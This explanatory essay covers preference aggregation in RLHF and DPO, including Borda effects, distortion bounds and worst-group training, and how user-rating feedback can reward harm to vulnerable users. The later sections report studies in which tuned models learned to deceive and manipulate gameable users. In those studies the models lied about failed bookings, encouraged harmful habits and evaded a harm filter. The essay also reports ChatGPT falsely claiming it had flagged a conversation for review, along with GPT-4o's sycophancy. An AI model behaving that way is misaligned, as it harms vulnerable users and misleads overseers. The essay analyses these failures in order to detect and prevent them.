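When the minority chooses B 90% of the time, the pooled reward correctly ranks A as better on average. Even a perfect estimate of the average would reduce the minority's unwanted answers only from 88% to 81%. Once the minority chooses B more than about 97.5% of the time, B has the higher average utility, but the pooled reward still favours A. It would do so even if the minority chose B every time, because A would still win 54% of comparisons.

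This calculation treats choosing an answer 99% of the time as evidence of a stronger preference than choosing one 60% of the time. That is only justified if everyone's choices are equally sensitive to differences in utility, meaning they have the same β. The minority may instead be reading the answers more carefully. If its β were 26% higher than the majority's, average utility would no longer favour B.

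### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company tunes a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The tuned assistant mentions the grant less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out whether they can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income hidden context because it affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model.

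They prove that a pooled reward deals with hidden context by ranking answers according to their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, every answer y satisfies

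average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher count must have the higher score.

The Borda count scores each answer by the number of head-to-head votes it wins. The majority's favourite always wins when there are two answers, but it can lose when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven head-to-head votes and blue wins six, so the Borda count puts red first although three of the five people prefer blue.

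Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward then ranks answers by how many pairs they win. In the worked case, this step would put blue first and erase the minority's choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result in RLHF's favour, that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, who will seldom belong to a rare group.

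The Borda count also depends on which other answers the developer includes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. A model tuned with DPO favours the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the sample, but favours the first when the third makes up 4%. This happens even with unlimited data. Near-duplicate answers can have the same effect, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and a language model readily produces many paraphrases of one answer.

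To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from people's answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons would change the Borda ranking. The researchers calculated these comparisons from a choice model instead of collecting them from the respondents.

Pooling is sometimes more reliable than this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fits ordinary noise better than the Pell Grant case, where disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer. The Borda count also tends to favour compromises, which Shirali and colleagues treat as a fault. In their example, one type of user values a long summary at 4, another values a short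 one at 4, and both value a medium one at 1. A third type values only the medium one, also at 1. Average utility favours the extremes, but DPO picks medium. DPO is right by the standard of the worst-off group, though, because the medium summary gives everyone 1 and either extreme gives two types nothing.

The clearest evidence from real labels comes from differences in raters' instructions, not differences between groups of people. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label without information about which was which.

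### What the impossibility result rules out

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, approach pooling from the position of one group. They assume that rewards are linear in some features of the answer, with parameters φ for the pooled reward and φ_k for group k's own reward. The distance between the two is at least

ε · (1 − p_k) / (4D),

where D is a cap on the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their choice probabilities are. With more, it measures how much further group k is from some other group j than any third group is from j, and the result applies only if that is positive. Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a minimum gap between what the pooled policy achieves for the group and what a policy tuned for that group alone would achieve, counting the KL penalty in both.

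The gap grows as a group becomes smaller, because it scales with 1 − p_k, where p_k is the group's share. This matters when comparing a minority with a majority, since in a 90/10 split the factor is nine times larger for the minority. Among rare groups, size makes almost no difference, since the factor is 0.9 for a group of 10% and 0.999 for a group of 0.1%. For these groups, the gap depends much more on how unusual their preferences are.

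The paper calls this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but the theorem shows only that the resulting policy cannot match every group's ideal. No fixed policy can do that when groups want opposite things, whatever its training objective. The theorem therefore establishes that a single policy falls short of at least one group's ideal, but not whether pooling feedback widens the shortfall.

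The experiments are more informative about pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes, then trained a single reward model on their choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the choices of the group that would later be the minority 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the majority was twice as large and 42% when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, was 68.6% with equal groups and 68.9% at ten to one, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the drop for the minority.

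They also tuned models on these rewards and had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' answers with the untuned model's on 50 prompts. Judged by the minority's tastes, the tuned model won 52% to 54% of the time across three pairs of groups when the groups were equal in size, but only 45% to 46% when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. All the users were synthetic, and 50 prompts make each figure imprecise. But all three ten-to-one results were below 50%, which suggests that pooling can leave a minority worse off than no preference tuning at all.

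### How far the average can fall

In the worked case, pooling picks the wrong answer, but the loss in average utility is small. If utilities run from 0 to 1, someone who chooses their favourite answer over their least favourite 99% of the time has a β of about 4.6. With that β, B is worth 1 to the minority and A is worth 0.088 to the majority. Always giving A yields an average utility of 0.079, compared with 0.1 for always giving B, which is a distortion of 1.26.

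Gölz and colleagues work out how bad it can get. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. To prove it, they construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer, and everyone else gets a little from each of the other answers. They balance the numbers so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The special answer is far better on average, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

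RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher. Without a KL constraint, it is at most the square of that limit, or about 5.5 at the same β, and for large β it can reach at least about β. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in β. An example with only three answers, a, b and c, shows this. Suppose β is 4.6 and 95% of users value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. The other 5% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The developer's comparisons include c about 100 times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often users choose them over c. Few people in the majority choose either one over c, but the minority nearly always chooses b over c, which is enough to give b a higher score than a.

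This does no harm as long as the model can give c, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never gives c, the KL constraint leaves the tuned model to choose between a and b, and it gives b. The average utility of b is 0.05, about a quarter of the 0.21 that a would give. If β is 10, a minority of 3 in 10,000 is enough to cause the error, and the average utility of a is over 300 times that of b.

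In this construction, the rare group gets its favourite answer and nearly everyone else is worse off, so an exponential distortion for the population is not by itself evidence of harm to minorities.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the trap by not giving answers scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL limit. In the example it would choose a over b, because 73% of the majority's direct choices between them favour a. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit that applies to every method, however the developer samples the comparisons. For any two answers x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), they first show that

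P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · [U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)], with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β.

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best available policy, so the left-hand side, averaged over the two policies' answers, is at least zero. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the limit given above.

However, Nash learning does not protect a group from being outvoted. In the worked case, A wins 54.1% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL constraint would always give A, just as RLHF would.

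In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential result to a mismatch between the preference data and the reference model. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it replies to.) They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model gives it. If developers clip extreme rewards, distortion in a representative range of penalty strengths grows roughly as β times B. When the data and the reference model match, it grows only in proportion to β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. In the three-answer construction, c dominates the data and is almost absent from the reference model. If the reference model gives c one time in a million, B is about 14.

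*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that diverse preferences don't usually break RLHF on their own, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This correction seems fair. Developers who sample both answers in each comparison from the reference model have no mismatch. Developers introduce one if they reuse other models' answers, such as those in PRISM, or follow Zhang and colleagues in deliberately varying the answers to suit more people.

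Neither result limits how much any one group can lose, since a policy can have a distortion of 1 for the population and still give a minority nothing. Limiting that loss requires separate guarantees for each group, such as those of Brodkey and colleagues.

### The case for average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy serving everyone should maximise the average of the groups' rewards. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so they reason that adding 5 to all of one group's utilities should not change the training target. Maximising the average meets this requirement because the addition raises every answer's average by the same amount, whereas maximising the lowest group's utility does not, because the addition can change which group is lowest. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet the requirement.

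The proof covers rules that combine the groups' rewards for one answer at a time. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the reference model and maximise the smallest gain. This objective is also well defined, because the unknown level of each group's reward cancels out in the subtraction. Average reward is therefore a sensible default for a single policy, but the theorem does not establish whether it is fair. Shirali and colleagues consider fairness a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

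Anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to determine which option is better on average. In the worked case, A wins 54.1% of comparisons, but B is better on average. If everybody chose A 54.1% of the time, the data would be the same, but A would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who never choose by mistake, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

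Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps, even if the developer knows nothing else about that person. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, independently. In the uniform population, 29.3% choose A both times, compared with 32.4% in the mixed population. Asking roughly 500 people twice would usually detect the difference. In practice people remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions and use it to estimate how much people disagree. They then add a correction for that disagreement to DPO.

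The correction uses the amount of disagreement but not its direction. In a simulation with three equally common types, it brought the policy closer to the optimum. In the worked case, it would make things worse by widening A's lead from 0.16 to about 0.19.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a different repair with a similar weakness. It shows that, for linear utilities and normally distributed features, a pooled reward weights people by how unpredictable their choices are, so it discounts those with the strongest preferences most. The paper replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model predicts the right winner in each comparison. On simulated personas calibrated to real people, this cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the guarantee requires disagreement to be symmetric around the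 average. A small group with a strong preference on one side breaks that symmetry, and in the worked case the new loss would still choose A.

With feedback from every group on every pair of answers, a developer can find the policy that is best on average. Shirali and colleagues make DPO consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer given unlimited data, by keeping only the comparisons on which all groups agree. This works because the odds of all groups preferring one answer, rather than all preferring the other, depend on the sum of their utility gaps.

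This wastes a lot of data. If we treat the worked case as ten equally common types, nine of which prefer A, only about one panel in 2,800 with one member of each type is unanimous. Unanimous panels choose B 72% of the time, correctly ranking B above A. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons has to discard any on which the types disagree. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. They had drawn new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

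One proposed alternative takes fewer resources. The developer trains a reward model for each group, averages the models' scores weighted by group share, uses the averages to relabel the comparisons, and then runs ordinary DPO. This method uses all the data, but it needs group labels and enough comparisons from each group.

### Telling outvoting from poor estimation

The pooled reward model's accuracy on a group's own comparisons is a useful early clue. A model that has learned nothing about the group should be correct about half the time. If it is correct much less often, it has learned preferences that conflict with the group's, as happened with the simulated minority, where accuracy was 42%. Accuracy above half proves little, because most groups agree about most answers.

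A stronger test is to refit the reward model on the same comparisons with the group label as an extra input. If the refitted model predicts the group's held-out choices much better, the data contained the group's preferences and pooling had averaged them away. In the worked case, the refitted model would score B about 4.6 higher than A for the minority, while the pooled model scores A 0.16 higher than B. The developer should also refit with randomly shuffled labels, to check that the improvement comes from the groups and not from a larger model. If the real labels don't improve the predictions, the groups may have similar preferences, or the minority may have supplied too few comparisons to show how it differs.

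Adding data can distinguish between those explanations, but collecting more comparisons only from the rare group also increases its influence on the pooled reward. In the worked case, the pooled reward switches to B once the minority supplies about 17% of the comparisons, even if the original estimates were already perfect. To test estimation alone, the developer has to weight the comparisons so that each group's influence stays the same.

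| Change | If the majority outvotes the group | If the group has too little data |
|---|---|---|
| Refit with group labels, same data | Predictions for the group improve clearly | Little or unstable improvement |
| More data from everyone, same shares | Pooled reward stays wrong for the group | Predictions for the group improve |
| More data from the group, its influence held fixed | Pooled reward stays wrong for the group | Predictions for the group improve |
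| More data from the group, its influence allowed to grow | Pooled reward moves towards the group | Predictions for the group improve |

A group can suffer from both problems, in which case labels start to help only after the developer has collected more of its data.

Once each group has its own reward model, averaging the models' rewards by group share shows whether the pooled reward was also wrong about the average. This takes more data than finding out which answer a group prefers. If the minority chooses B in 99 of 100 comparisons, its true rate could plausibly be from 94.6% to nearly 100%. B has the higher average reward only if the true rate is above 97.5%, so 100 comparisons are too few to tell. About 500 would be enough if the observed rate stayed at 99%.

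A developer without group labels can still look for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. They calculate r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from disagreement about the same answer, which collecting more data does not remove. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so values can be compared only within the same version. Careless raters also lower r², and a group of 1% would hardly affect it.

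The other option is to cluster annotators by their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues alternated between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explained their choices and refitting the models. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right cluster. But the test used two equally large groups with clearly different tastes, and GPT-4 simulated all the annotators.

The problem may also come from neither pooled feedback nor too few comparisons. The reward model may already rank the group's preferred answer higher, while the tuned model rarely gives it because the reference model hardly ever did. In the worked case, if the reference model gives B 1% of the time, tuning on the true average raises that to only about 2.5%. A developer can check for this by comparing the reward model's scores with the assistant's answers. If the scores are right but the answers are wrong, the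 developer needs a weaker KL penalty or a better reference model, and neither group labels nor more comparisons will help.

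## Checking whether user ratings reward harm to vulnerable users

Group labels and extra comparisons help only if people's ratings reflect what is good for them. If an assistant can earn high ratings without doing users good, being cautious where data is scarce doesn't help either, because misleading ratings can be plentiful and consistent.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why a user might reward a harmful answer. People like having their views confirmed. They rate an answer straight away, though its effects may take weeks to appear. They often can't see what the assistant did, such as whether it completed a booking. A few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose, to steer the model.

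Paid annotators have some of these weaknesses too, but they usually judge conversations that reveal nothing about them, so the model can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's own messages describe the person who will rate the answer, so the model can target that person, and an assistant with memory may have many more details to use.

Whether this pays depends on how well the conversation gives users away. Williams and colleagues call users gameable if harmful means can win good ratings from them. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by g if the user is gameable and lowers it by l otherwise. The harmful answer earns a higher rating on average when

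q · g > (1 − q) · l.

If g and l are equal, q must exceed one half. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds that a user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so a single clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Two independent clues, each eight times as common, would also be enough.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, it talked to a second language model that played the user and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers tuned the model on these conversations with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 opening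 situations across four settings, so the model never got the same one twice.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
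| Advice | A user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the first runs, every simulated user was gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more tickets. The tuned model called the plan clever and explained how to do it unnoticed.

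Real people in therapy often value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in that setting gameable, meaning that their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other profiles described people who make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the tuned model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the vast majority of other users appropriate advice.

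Training on only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples may have contributed. That is 6.25% of conversations, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied nearly a third of the positive examples while making up only 2% of users. Ratings from real users can be similarly skewed, as Meta's heart reactions were.

A profile that describes a user as gullible is an unrealistically strong clue, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. With no profiles and only faint hints in the messages, it struggled to target gameable users in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. When both groups opened with identical messages and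 differed only in their later replies, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Mistakenly targeting other users lowers average ratings more when gameable users are rarer, so these tests don't establish that weak clues would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable.

The effect was not peculiar to one small model. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

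### Why safety data, filters and standard tests fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harm by mixing public safety datasets, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training on user feedback. Even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. Presumably the safety data covered general requests, while user ratings still rewarded harm in certain conversations.

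The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that it let through. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle steering. The model could stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini, the model used as the filter, missed this even though it had access to the failed booking and its prompt included an explanation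 that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

Standard tests missed most of this. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. They also tested whether the model completes unfinished sentences in a toxic way. Training often left these scores unchanged even when all users were gameable, and when only 2% were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

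None of these tests includes a gambler looking for reassurance, or a profile that would trigger the targeted behaviour. The harmful behaviour could carry over to new situations, since a model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. But the tests were too unlike the conversations in which users had rated harmful replies highly. Adding safety data improved the test scores without fixing the behaviour, which in one respect made matters worse.

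Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked a tuned model to write out its reasons before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the result carries over to real people

The researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would rate harmful answers, and they chose the 2% figure. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do when such raters exist, but not how many real people rate this way. Some details were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a risk in the advice setting went on to enjoy it.

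OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, but the share is only about a thirtieth of the 2% in the experiment. If a harmful answer gained as much in ratings from each user in this group as it lost from each other user, giving it in response to a clue would raise the average rating only if the clue were over 1,400 times as common in this group as among other users. Writing for hours about a secret mission may well be that distinctive. Gameable users need not be ill, so the two groups could differ greatly in size.

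Later studies have tested parts of the mechanism on real people. Meta's experiment with hearts randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each. Han and colleagues found that the most heavily tuned version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, in addition to repeating sign-offs. This supports the claim that training on live reactions can train a model to elicit them, but the experiment involved no targeting of vulnerable people.

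Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to checking this in *Who's in Charge?*. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs or that the person hands over moral judgements or important decisions to the AI. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user was.

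In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Together, these findings are consistent with the concern that ratings favour harm to the people most exposed to it. But they don't establish that training on ratings caused the behaviour, or that vulnerable people get worse answers to the same request, since vulnerable people may ask for validation more often. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, with no alternative answer for comparison.

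Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 synthetic prompts that invited disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. The reward model didn't favor them, as users apparently did, but it did little to prevent them.

### The GPT-4o update

Four kinds of checks did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic update in April 2025. The update included a new reward signal from users' ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers, but its early assessment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

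The results of the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and so neglected harm the model might do to trusting ones. Users approved of the model in a small live trial, but this was weak evidence that it was better, because such trials partly measure thumbs-up rates and the training had rewarded thumbs-ups. The only warning came from hands-on testing, in which some experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later described that as the wrong call.

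OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, but volunteers could easily like a flattering model too, and they may include few vulnerable people.

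In its first statement, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions develop over time. A user quoted the statement in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum. The changes OpenAI announced did not include separate results for vulnerable users.

### Conversations with people who came to harm

Restoring the old version did not end the problem. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in May 2025 under the delusion that he had to save the world. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, analysed over a million words of his conversations with ChatGPT. Futurism reports that OpenAI's own classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement".

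*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Like users of the simulated booking assistant, Brooks could not see whether the report had gone through. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team, one reply encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Any thumbs-up from the preceding weeks would already have counted in the model's favour.

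*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

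Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A developer who treats long conversations as a sign of satisfaction would count that as success. However, Moore and colleagues selected people who had come to harm, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether training on ratings produced the behaviour.

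Plaintiffs have made stronger claims in lawsuits. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 that allege addiction, delusions and suicide. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours. These allegations don't establish what caused the harm.

### Asking again later

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, formalise this. In simplified form, an immediate rating of answer y measures

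Σ b(s | y) · u(s), summed over possible outcomes s,

where b(s | y) is how likely the user thinks outcome s is after reading the answer, and u(s) is how good that outcome would be. An assistant can raise this sum by helping the user reach a better outcome, or just by making the user more optimistic. A rating given after the outcome removes the second option.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what would happen after the user's decision, and collected the rating after the simulation. An inaccurate simulation can still help, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence the simulation's predictions.

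They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants with 200 people. One version was trained on ratings that simulated users gave immediately, and the other on ratings they gave after a simulated outcome. Participants had to find a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.

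| Version of the assistant | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who used only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. But shoppers learned the outcome within minutes, while the effects of bad advice about drugs or a marriage can take months to appear. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) describes a review that links emotional use of chatbots both to short-term relief from loneliness and to severe harm, and a survey the next day might detect only the relief.

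Collecting ratings later also fails when people never recognise the harm. In the Claude data, conversations in which users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values got fewer thumbs-up than average, often because the users already regretted it, but those in which users had come to believe something false got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues found that most of these users still held the false belief. They would probably give the same rating a month later, so someone else has to judge whether the conversation was good for them.

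### A checking procedure

Developers should compare the new model with the current release on conversations from the same traffic as the ratings, including users' profiles and memories. They can have a classifier grade each user's vulnerability, for example on Sharma and colleagues' four-level scale from none to severe. They should give the classifier only the messages the user sent before the answer being tested, because a harmful answer could otherwise affect the grade. They will need to oversample vulnerable users to get usable estimates.

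Judges who can't see the ratings then assess whether each answer was good for the user. They should see any failed tool calls that were hidden from the user. An automated judge can assess most of the answers if clinicians check a sample, though the clinicians in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues often disagreed with each other. An invented example in which 0.5% of users are vulnerable shows why their results need to be reported separately.

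| Users | Thumbs-up, current model | Thumbs-up, new model | Harmful answers, current model | Harmful answers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 70% | 71% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Vulnerable | 70% | 90% | 3% | 40% |
| All | 70.0% | 71.1% | 1.01% | 1.00% |

On average, the new model is more popular and slightly safer, but among vulnerable users, ratings and harm rise together, which is the pattern to look for.

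Grouping users by vulnerability would miss a model that selectively harms people with some unrelated trait, such as liking red. Judges should also read the conversations with the largest rise in predicted rating, whoever the user is, and look for traits shared by the users in the harmful ones. They can then test whether a shared trait affects the model's answer by changing only that trait in a user's profile and running the conversation again.

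Some weeks later, the developer should ask a random sample of users from each group what they did with the advice and how it turned out. The developer should also account for those who don't reply, because the people worst affected may have stopped using the product. People's actions can be more informative than their reports. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Participants' decisions had real stakes, so researchers could measure changes in behaviour as well as belief.

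If ratings and welfare move in opposite directions for some group, the developer should stop using that group's ratings as a reward. This includes negative ratings as well as positive ones, because users in the simulated booking setting gave bad ratings to honest reports of an error. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the whole check, since blocking one harmful tactic may lead the model to a subtler one.

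## Training for the worst-served group

A rare group may get poor answers even when its ratings reflect what is good for it. In that case, a developer can keep one model for everyone but change what training rewards, giving the group's feedback more weight than the group's size alone would give it.

### Reweighting

The simplest change multiplies each group's part of the loss by a weight. If L_k is the average Bradley–Terry or DPO loss on group k's comparisons, the developer minimises

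Σ_k w_k · L_k, where the weights w_k add up to 1.

Ordinary pooled training sets w_k to each group's share of the comparisons. Using each group's share of users, p_k, instead corrects for groups that give little feedback for their size, such as people who never leave hearts on Meta's chatbot. Giving every group the same weight goes much further, because a group of 1% then has as much influence as a group of 99%.

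In the earlier example, where most users mildly prefer A and a tenth strongly prefer B, pooled training gives A 84% of the time. When the two groups are weighted equally, A wins only 30.5% of the weighted comparisons and the tuned model gives A about 0.03% of the time, so the majority loses instead of the minority. Some weight in between would produce a mixture, but a developer can't determine from the comparisons which mixture is right.

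Giving a rare group heavy weight also makes the estimates noisier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from the rare group. If the two groups have equal total weight, each comparison from the rare group counts 99 times as much as one from the majority, even if it was a careless click. By the usual formula, the whole dataset then has an effective sample size of about 400 equally weighted comparisons.

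### Raising the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, sets the weights by how well each group is doing instead of by its size. The objective is to

maximise over π: [the lowest, over groups k, of the average of r_k(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_k is a reward model for group k and the averages are over the answers that π gives. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells a society to maximise the utility of whoever has least. Training goes as follows:

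1. Cluster the annotators by their choices, unless the groups are already known.
2. Fit a reward model to each cluster's comparisons.
3. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
4. Take a reinforcement learning step that raises that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, and return to step 3.

A different group may come lowest after each step, so training can go back and forth between them. By the minimax theorem, the policy at which it should settle is one that a developer could also have reached with fixed weights:

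π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y) / λ) / Z(x).

Worst-group training is therefore also a kind of reweighting. Unlike simple reweighting, it averages the groups' rewards rather than their choices, which avoids the error that made the pooled reward rank A above B.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 on film reviews, where 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

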